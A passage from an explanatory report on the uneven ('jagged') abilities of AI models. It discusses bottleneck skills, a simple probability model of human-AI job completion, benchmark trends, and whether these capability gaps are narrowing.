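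Mollick also expects developers to work on the bottlenecks, so progress will come in jumps. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for a single problem that holds back a whole system. For example, AI could plan a good slide presentation long before it could draw one. Once Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could produce clear text and diagrams, the whole task suddenly became possible. Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick disputes, thinks uneven abilities will stop mattering because AI keeps improving while human ability stays about the same, so even AI's weakest skills will eventually surpass those of humans.

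Coey offers a simple model of a job in which every step must succeed, so the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a job has ten steps and a person has a 95% chance of success at each, while an AI has a 99% chance at nine of them and 50% at the last. The person finishes the job 60% of the time and the AI 46%. If the person does only the last step and the AI does the rest, they succeed 87% of the time. If developers then raise the AI's chance at its weak step to 95%, the AI succeeds 87% of the time alone. A single weakness in an AI can therefore keep people employed for years until fixing it makes them unnecessary.

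The calculation assumes that people know which step to take over. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, mostly with older AI, as evidence that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two does alone.

### What the trends show

Some weaknesses, such as clock reading and freelance projects, have shrunk quickly once someone measured them. According to Stanford figures reported by TinyFish (2026), AI models' scores on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, compared with 72% for people.

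*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) goes slightly too far in concluding that the failures of models that have since been replaced are no evidence of what the next model can't do. When a weakness persists through several generations, that is some evidence that it is hard to fix. The clearest example is models' inability to keep learning from one job to the next.

It is less clear whether profiles as a whole are becoming more even. Coey thinks the gap between the best and worst abilities is growing, because the best abilities keep improving while every model still makes basic mistakes. The scores by Hendrycks and colleagues were slightly less even for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. The jaggedness index fell between two versions of Gemini, but that comparison used only two tasks. Neither comparison covers the models of late 2026.

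Published trends probably make weaknesses look easier to fix than they are, because developers target weaknesses that have their own benchmarks rather than ones nobody measures. Morris and colleagues expect uneven abilities to last but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked. To do that, it would need to keep and build on what it learned, which current models still do poorly.
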